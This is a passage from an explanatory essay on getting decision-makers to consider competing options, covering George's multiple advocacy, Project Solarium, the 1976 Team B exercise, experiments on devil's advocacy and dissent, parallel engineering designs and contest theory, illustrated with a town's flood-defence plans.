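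To find omissions, the council needs access to the drafts left off the short list, with a reason for rejecting each one. Someone other than the list's author can then check a random sample. If 5% of a large pile of rejected drafts deserved a place, a sample of twenty would include at least one of them 64% of the time. A second person could also make a separate short list from the same drafts, and the council could ask about any plan that appears on only one of the lists.

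The council can also ask questions that the list's author didn't choose, such as what the best plan is for under 70 million, or the best one without a wall. The first question would bring back the buyout. This works like modelling to generate alternatives, and it can reveal a missing plan even if the author left it out by accident.

None of these checks will find an option that no proposer thought of. In another exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, army students used an AI system to plan a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the system mentioned Taiwan, and the instructor running the exercise noticed the omission.

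## Competing teams in government and engineering

Governments have tried to prevent such omissions by making sure that somebody argues for each option. The best-known theory of how to do this is the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy". In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), George advised presidents to turn disagreements between their departments into a managed debate, rather than suppress them or let the departments bargain them away in private.

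### How multiple advocacy works

In George's design, officials from different departments each argue for an option, and outsiders argue for options that no department wants to defend. A neutral manager, the "custodian", runs the debate, and the president hears it and decides. George thought the president's national security adviser should be the custodian.

The custodian has to find an advocate for every option worth hearing, but a weak advocate may be little better than none. An official may lack analysts, information, skill in argument, access to the president or allies in Congress, and George wanted the custodian to supply what was missing. In the flood case, a construction company with twenty engineers might propose the wall while a retired biologist proposes the wetland. The custodian would lend the biologist an engineer so that the council would not have to compare a costed design with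 a sketch.

Debate also takes time. George acknowledged that a crisis strains the system when a balanced hearing matters most. He cited simulations in which people facing a crisis considered fewer alternatives. In other experiments, though, people searched harder under moderate stress than under no stress.

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* lists nine ways in which foreign policymaking can break down, drawn from American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. In some, the president hears a debate that leaves out the real alternatives, or hears no debate because the advisers have already settled their differences. In another, only a plan's advocates have tested its assumptions, as happened with the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, the US government looked for a second source of information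 only after it had decided to send troops.

Advisers may also share a fear without any of them raising it with the president. By one account, Truman's advisers dreaded a Chinese attack on American forces in Korea in November 1950, but nobody urged him to change the general's orders. But George added that before the attack, Chinese troops had disappeared from the battlefield for a while and the fear had eased.

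To stay neutral, the custodian shouldn't also advise the president on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's political power or carry out decisions. A custodian who favours one option has a reason to let the others be presented badly. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which role an official is playing. When President Johnson considered a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, in some accounts his adviser McGeorge Bundy was protecting the president's options, while in others he was waiting for a chance to block the plan.

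### Groupthink and its opposite

In the same year, Irving Janis used several of the same decisions to develop his theory of groupthink, in which members of close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve unity. He argued that they also overestimate their chances and shield the leader from critics. Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis a year later, when Kennedy had his advisers work in subgroups and stayed away from some of their meetings.

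The evidence for groupthink theory is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters code historical accounts of government decisions. The ratings broadly matched Janis's division of the decisions into good and bad cases. But groupthink was associated with faulty procedures, such as a leader announcing a preference early, and not with how close-knit the group was, which Janis had considered the main cause.

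Many advisory groups already disagree too much. *The Polythink Syndrome* (Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne, 2016) describes groups so divided that they can't form a coherent policy, and lists conflict, confusion and leaks among the symptoms. If a president's advisers already air their disputes in the press, the president may need a custodian to manage the debate more than another advocate.

### Destler's reply

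In *Comment*, a reply to George in the same journal, I. M. Destler (1972) of the Brookings Institution objected that George had defined the custodian's job carefully but said very little about where its holder would get the power to do it. George's model was Robert Cutler, who ran Eisenhower's National Security Council. Destler thought Cutler had had far less influence than George's custodian would need. The custodian would have to get much of that influence from the president's confidence, but George rules out the obvious ways to earn it, which are giving good advice and getting things done.

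Destler also stressed the problem of getting a decision carried out. He quoted Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's adviser, who called it "nonsense" to believe that officials consistently carry out a president's orders. Theodore Sorensen, who had worked for Kennedy, noted that a president who chooses between two pieces of advice also chooses between two advisers, and will be slow to overrule the one who has to carry out the decision. An open debate makes this worse, since everyone sees who lost.

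George (1972), in *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler*, complained that Destler had ignored the drawbacks of Nixon's more centralised system. He also listed cases in which multiple advocacy seemed to have steered presidents away from questionable options, including the crises over islands near Taiwan in 1954–55 and 1958 and over Laos in 1961. He counted the American decision not to intervene in Indochina in 1954 as another success, but conceded that none of the participants had an adequate analysis of the situation, even though their debate was unusually vigorous. Even a well-run debate can therefore reach a good decision by luck, or a bad one because all the participants lack the same knowledge.

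Nixon's system also succeeded in the case of biological weapons. According to Destler, only the Army really wanted them, but neither the Secretary of State nor the Secretary of Defense would accept the political consequences of recommending against them, so the question did not reach the president until Nixon's staff required a study of the options. Nixon then renounced the weapons. This supports George's concern for unpopular options, though a central staff got the result without a contest between departments.

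Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, tested the theory on four Carter administration decisions, on arms control, the war in the Horn of Africa, relations with China and the fall of the Shah of Iran. The administration came close to George's model in its first two years. When the advisers broadly agreed, the procedure didn't produce several options. In those cases the custodian could improve the debate by joining it, contrary to George's rule. Moens concluded that presidents should look for a range of opinions when they appoint advisers, because no procedure can supply that range later.

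In an article adapted from their 2009 book on national security advisers, Daalder and Destler still wanted the adviser to be an honest broker between officials, but also indispensable to the president. George returned to the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but governments had applied multiple advocacy so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate.

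### Project Solarium

President Eisenhower had already run a contest much like the one George recommended. In May 1953, in the White House solarium, he and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed to have separate teams develop rival policies towards the Soviet Union.

In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953), Eisenhower asked to borrow "specially selected officers". The attached plan proposed three teams of five, mixing diplomats, officers and economists, and matched their skills to the policy each team would argue for. Team A needed people who knew past policy intimately, and Team C needed "imaginative" planners with experience of subversion. George Kennan, who had devised the existing policy of containment, led Team A. According to *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023), Major General James McCormack led Team B and Vice Admiral Richard Conolly led Team C.

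The teams worked for six weeks at the National War College in Washington. Their cover story was that they were reviewing education in national security. They had separate assignments but drew on the same information, and the CIA, the State Department and the military chiefs were scheduled to brief them. One small staff, including an adviser on costs, served all three teams. The teams were also to meet often in joint sessions and rehearse twice before a panel, so they could correct mistakes before presenting to the president. On 16 July 1953 each team presented its case to Eisenhower and his senior officials.

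*Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) summarised the teams' cases. Council staff wrote the summaries, but each team's representatives had to agree to them, which made it harder for the staff to slant a case they disliked.

| Team | Policy it had to develop | Some of its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A | Contain Soviet power for years without much raising the risk of general war | Keep large forces, strengthen allies and negotiate the reunification of Germany |
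| B | Draw a line and threaten general war if communist forces cross it | Keep a free hand if local communists take power on the American side of the line |
| C | Push back communist control | Defeat China's army in Korea if there is no truce, and later try to overthrow the governments of Eastern Europe |

The debate revealed the teams' underlying disagreement. Team C held that the Soviet Union would not fall apart by itself but "must and can be shaken apart". Team A saw signs that the country was changing, and asked what Team C would put in place of the Soviet government if the United States won a war. The summary concluded that the differences between A and C could not be reconciled. Eisenhower had asked the teams to combine their best features into one policy, but the teams feared a watered-down compromise, so Cutler and the Council's staff took over the work.

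The administration's policy paper of October 1953, NSC 162/2, kept containment, didn't try to push communism back by force, and relied on nuclear weapons because they cost less than large armies. A 1956 article in *Fortune*, the first public account, described the outcome as a blend of A and B. But Eisenhower didn't adopt Team A's budget. Team A estimated that its programme would cost about 40 billion dollars a year and saw no urgent economic case for lower taxes, while his Treasury secretary wanted to cut government spending. According to the National Park Service, the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1961.

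It is hard to say how much the contest changed the decision. Eisenhower may have favoured a cheaper form of containment from the start and used the contest to let supporters of a more aggressive policy make their case and lose. The contest would then have been useful to him, but not as a way to discover the best option.

Solarium's reputation as a model of planning also came late. The documents stayed secret for more than thirty years, and Hudson found that no administration, including Eisenhower's own, made the exercise part of its official methods. Historians began to praise it in the 1980s, while revising their opinion of Eisenhower in general.

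### Team B

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused American intelligence agencies of repeatedly underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. A board of outside advisers to President Ford asked for a competing assessment. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside panels reassessed Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims, using the agencies' own classified evidence. People usually use "Team B" to mean the panel on strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

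Its report stated openly that the organisers had chosen people known to consider the Soviet threat more serious than the agencies did, but nobody assembled a panel of people who thought the agencies overestimated it.

Team B argued that the official estimators counted weapons but neglected intentions, and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union sought superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. The panel debated the official estimate's drafters that November, and by most accounts Team B's senior members overwhelmed the agencies' junior analysts. George had warned about this kind of mismatch between advocates.

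Several of the panel's estimates proved inaccurate. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the exercise after the government released the report, put the actual number at 235. The panel also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded in 2003 that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate had been wrong.

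A later CIA review found that the agencies had also overestimated for years how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B was raising estimates that already tended to be too high. Pipes continued to defend the panel's main point about Soviet doctrine. Evidence that Soviet planners took fighting a nuclear war seriously gives him some support, but it doesn't justify the panel's weapons estimates.

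Picking opponents of the official view could be justified, since a second adviser with the opposite bias can be more useful than a neutral one. But that works only if the first adviser has the bias the organisers assume. The organisers relied on Wohlstetter's charge about past forecasts, and they gave nobody the job of arguing that the new forecasts might be too high. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. By then the dispute had reached the newspapers, where opponents of arms control used it to support their case.

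### Assigned critics and real dissenters

If nobody in a group disagrees with a plan, the leader can order someone to disagree. Researchers have compared two ways of doing this. In devil's advocacy, one part of the group writes a plan and the other part attacks it without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the other part builds a rival plan on the opposite assumptions, and the two parts debate the plans.

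David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Small groups of business students analysed a company's situation, recommended a strategy and listed the assumptions behind it, and judges scored the results. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions, but its recommendations weren't clearly better than those from devil's advocacy. Students in the consensus groups were happier with the experience, more willing to accept the decision and keener to work together again. A council that must carry out its plan for ten years would have to weigh that acceptance against a somewhat better plan.

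In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy gave better results than an expert's unchallenged recommendation, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so. One possible reason is that a counterplan draws attention to its own merits and away from the original plan's faults, which a critique keeps in view. Most of the experiments used students and invented companies, and they lasted hours rather than years.

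In an earlier experiment, Joseph Bower set up 58 committees of three Harvard business students to choose investments, giving members of some committees shared goals and members of others differing goals. George took from Bower's work that conflict can improve a group's reasoning but also prevent it from agreeing. He pointed out that Bower's committees had no leader, and suggested that a leader with the power to decide could preserve the better reasoning and avoid deadlock.

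In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether assigned disagreement works as well as sincere disagreement. Small groups discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. In some groups one member sincerely held a minority view, and in others the experimenters assigned a member to argue that view. Sincere dissenters led the others to think of more and better solutions than assigned critics did, even when the group knew that the assigned critic believed the argument. In a related study, people who heard an assigned critic came up with more thoughts supporting their original view, as if answering the critic had reassured them.

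These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere ones and Schwenk compared them with no critic at all. Appointing a critic probably helps, and finding someone who really disagrees probably helps more. But sincere dissenters risk losing influence. In February 1965 Vice-President Humphrey opposed bombing North Vietnam, and Johnson reportedly shut him out of the inner circle for months. George Ball also opposed escalation but kept his place, partly as an official devil's advocate. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, thought the role had "domesticated" such critics, because colleagues could listen politely, feel they had heard both sides and carry on.

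### Running several designs until tests can choose

Engineers can often settle a disagreement with a test, which gives them a different reason to pursue several plans at once. Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, explained this reason in a 1961 paper on parallel research and development. Early estimates of a design's cost and performance are often badly wrong and gradually improve as the work proceeds, so a manager who picks one design at the outset chooses when the information is worst. Nelson recommended starting several designs and choosing among them after the cheap early stages. The argument is strongest when the designs differ, the estimates are uncertain, and early tests are cheap compared with the full project.

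Suppose the council needs a tidal gate. Several designs have the same expected cost, but their actual costs vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 4 million. A test costing 1 million reveals a design's actual cost. Each extra design saves less than the one before, as with picking the best of several plans. On average, a second design saves about 2.3 million, a third another 1.1 million and a fourth another 0.7 million. The council should test three, because the fourth test would cost more than it saved. If the standard deviation were 1 million, even the second test would cost more than it saved.

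The same reasoning tells the council when to drop a design. Suppose design B now looks *d* million more expensive than design A, and that the next round of tests will typically shift this gap by *s* million in either direction. Keeping B for another round is worth

*s* × [φ(*d*/*s*) − (*d*/*s*)(1 − Φ(*d*/*s*))] million,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. If *d* is 2 and *s* is 3, the option to switch is worth about 450,000, so the council should keep B if its share of the next round costs less than that. If *s* is 1, the option is worth only about 8,500. A design that is behind deserves more money as long as the next test could plausibly reverse the order.

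The wartime Manhattan Project shows how valuable a backup approach can be. Its scientists at first expected to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the new reactors would start reacting too early for this design to work, so they switched to implosion, which a smaller group had been studying since 1943. The project also developed several uranium enrichment methods in parallel and eventually used three of them in sequence. But money was almost no constraint, so the project is a poor guide to how many approaches an ordinary organisation should fund.

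### Set-based design at Toyota

Engineers often choose one design concept early and revise it until every department can accept it. Each revision can disrupt work another department has already done. In the 1990s, Allen Ward, Jeffrey Liker, Durward Sobek and colleagues described a different practice at Toyota, which they called set-based concurrent engineering.

Each department works out a range of designs it could accept. The departments then compare their ranges, look for the overlap, and narrow it step by step as they test prototypes. They avoid committing to a design until they have shown that it is feasible, and after that they try to stay within the agreed range so that nobody else's work becomes obsolete. The researchers called it a paradox that Toyota developed cars faster than its competitors even though it made unusually large numbers of models and prototypes and settled some dimensions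 late.

For the flood plans, the wall's designers might accept any height from 3 to 4.5 metres, the drainage engineers might handle a wall of up to 4 metres, and the road crew might need at least 3.5. The workable range is then 3.5 to 4 metres, and the town can choose within it after checking the tide record. If the wall's designers had first fixed the height at 4.5 metres, the drainage engineers would have had to send the design back. Comparing ranges catches conflicts between parts before anybody merges them into one plan.

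The evidence consists mostly of interviews and comparisons between a few companies. Toyota also had experienced engineers, close relations with suppliers and detailed records of what had worked before, so the comparisons can't show how much exploring sets of designs contributed. Exploring a set of designs is also much easier for an exhaust pipe than for a sea wall, because engineers can't build several versions of a sea wall.

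### A contest between two aircraft

After reading proposals from five companies, the US Air Force paid two of them in 1972 to build prototypes of a small fighter. General Dynamics built the single-engine YF-16 and Northrop the twin-engine YF-17. Both flew in 1974, and the same pilots tried both aircraft. In January 1975 the Air Force chose the YF-16, which had manoeuvred better, flown further on its fuel and was expected to cost less to run. The YF-16 also used the same engine as another Air Force fighter.

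A company can exaggerate an aircraft's range in a proposal, but this is harder when the customer's own pilots fly it. Paying both companies also meant that neither had to risk its own money to compete. The losing YF-17 was still useful because the two services valued different things. The Navy wanted an aircraft for its carriers and chose a design based on the YF-17, which became the F/A-18.

The fly-off was a limited test because the prototypes lacked much of the equipment that the production aircraft would carry, and the F-16 grew heavier as the Air Force gave it more tasks. A fly-off also cannot show how well a company will manage twenty years of production.

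### More rivals, less effort each

If only the winner gets paid, each added rival lowers everyone's chance of a reward and may lead them all to try less hard. In a standard model of contests, each of *n* equal rivals decides how much to spend, and the chance of winning a prize of value *V* equals a rival's share of the total spending. In equilibrium each spends

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

For a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, four spend 18.75 each and ten spend 9 each.

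More entries also make an exceptionally good one more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an entry's quality equals the effort behind it plus luck, and that effort follows the formula above. The table gives the expected quality of the best entry.

| Rivals | Effort of each | Best entry, little luck (standard deviation 5) | Best entry, much luck (standard deviation 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 28 | 42 |
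| 4 | 18.75 | 24 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 55 |

When luck matters little, the organiser should want few rivals, and when it matters a lot, many.

In 2011, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani found the same pattern in 9,661 software contests on the platform TopCoder. Adding competitors lowered the typical result, which is consistent with competitors making less effort. The best result still improved for problems that drew on several fields and had no clear best approach. For routine problems, the reduced effort outweighed the benefit of more attempts. Programmers can enter these contests in their spare time, and software can score much of their work. Designing a flood defence would take more work, so losing entrants might not enter again.

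### Conditions that recur

The Solarium teams covered policies from patience to confrontation, but the panel added in the 1976 exercise covered only one side of the official view. Moens found a similar gap under Carter, where advisers who thought alike produced few options. The organiser has to ensure a range of views when choosing people, and the dissent experiments suggest choosing people who already hold those views.

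The contest also needs someone to run it who has no entry of their own and has the decision-maker's backing. Eisenhower asked for Solarium and attended the presentations, and the Air Force ran its own test flights. Bush approved Team B, but the team argued directly with the people whose work it was attacking, and nobody was in a position to judge which side had the stronger argument on each point. Destler's question about where a custodian gets power is less pressing when the decision-maker wants the contest.

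In the better cases, the teams also had roughly equal information and resources. Solarium's teams heard the same briefings and shared a costing adviser, and the two aircraft companies received similar funding. Team B saw the same secret evidence as its opponents, but its debaters were much more senior. Giving teams equal information carries the same risk as the flood proposers' shared tide record.

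Finally, the engineers could test their designs. A gun-type bomb that won't work with the available plutonium fails however well its designers argue for it. Nobody could test claims about Soviet intentions this way, so seniority and eloquence had more influence. Where a quick test is impossible, the organiser can at least ask each team to state what it expects to see within a few years, as Team B in effect did with its forecast of Soviet bombers.

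These patterns come from a few famous cases that people chose after learning how they ended. George admitted that much of his theory rested on one special class of decisions about foreign crises. He also distinguished the quality of a decision from its outcome, which depends partly on unforeseeable events. But historians who already know the outcome may find it hard to judge the decision separately.

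Selection of this kind can make competing teams appear to improve decisions even if they don't. Suppose that governments set up competing teams for twenty decisions, that ten turn out well, and that decisions made without such teams turn out well just as often. If historians write about eight of the ten good outcomes and only two of the ten bad ones, competing teams will have succeeded in 80% of the published cases. Researchers could run a fairer test by listing every decision of a certain kind before looking at the results, recording how each one was made, and then comparing the outcomes. Boudreau and colleagues could do something close to this because a platform had recorded thousands of contests. Nobody has such a record of presidential decisions, and the thirty years of secrecy around Solarium show why one would be difficult to compile.
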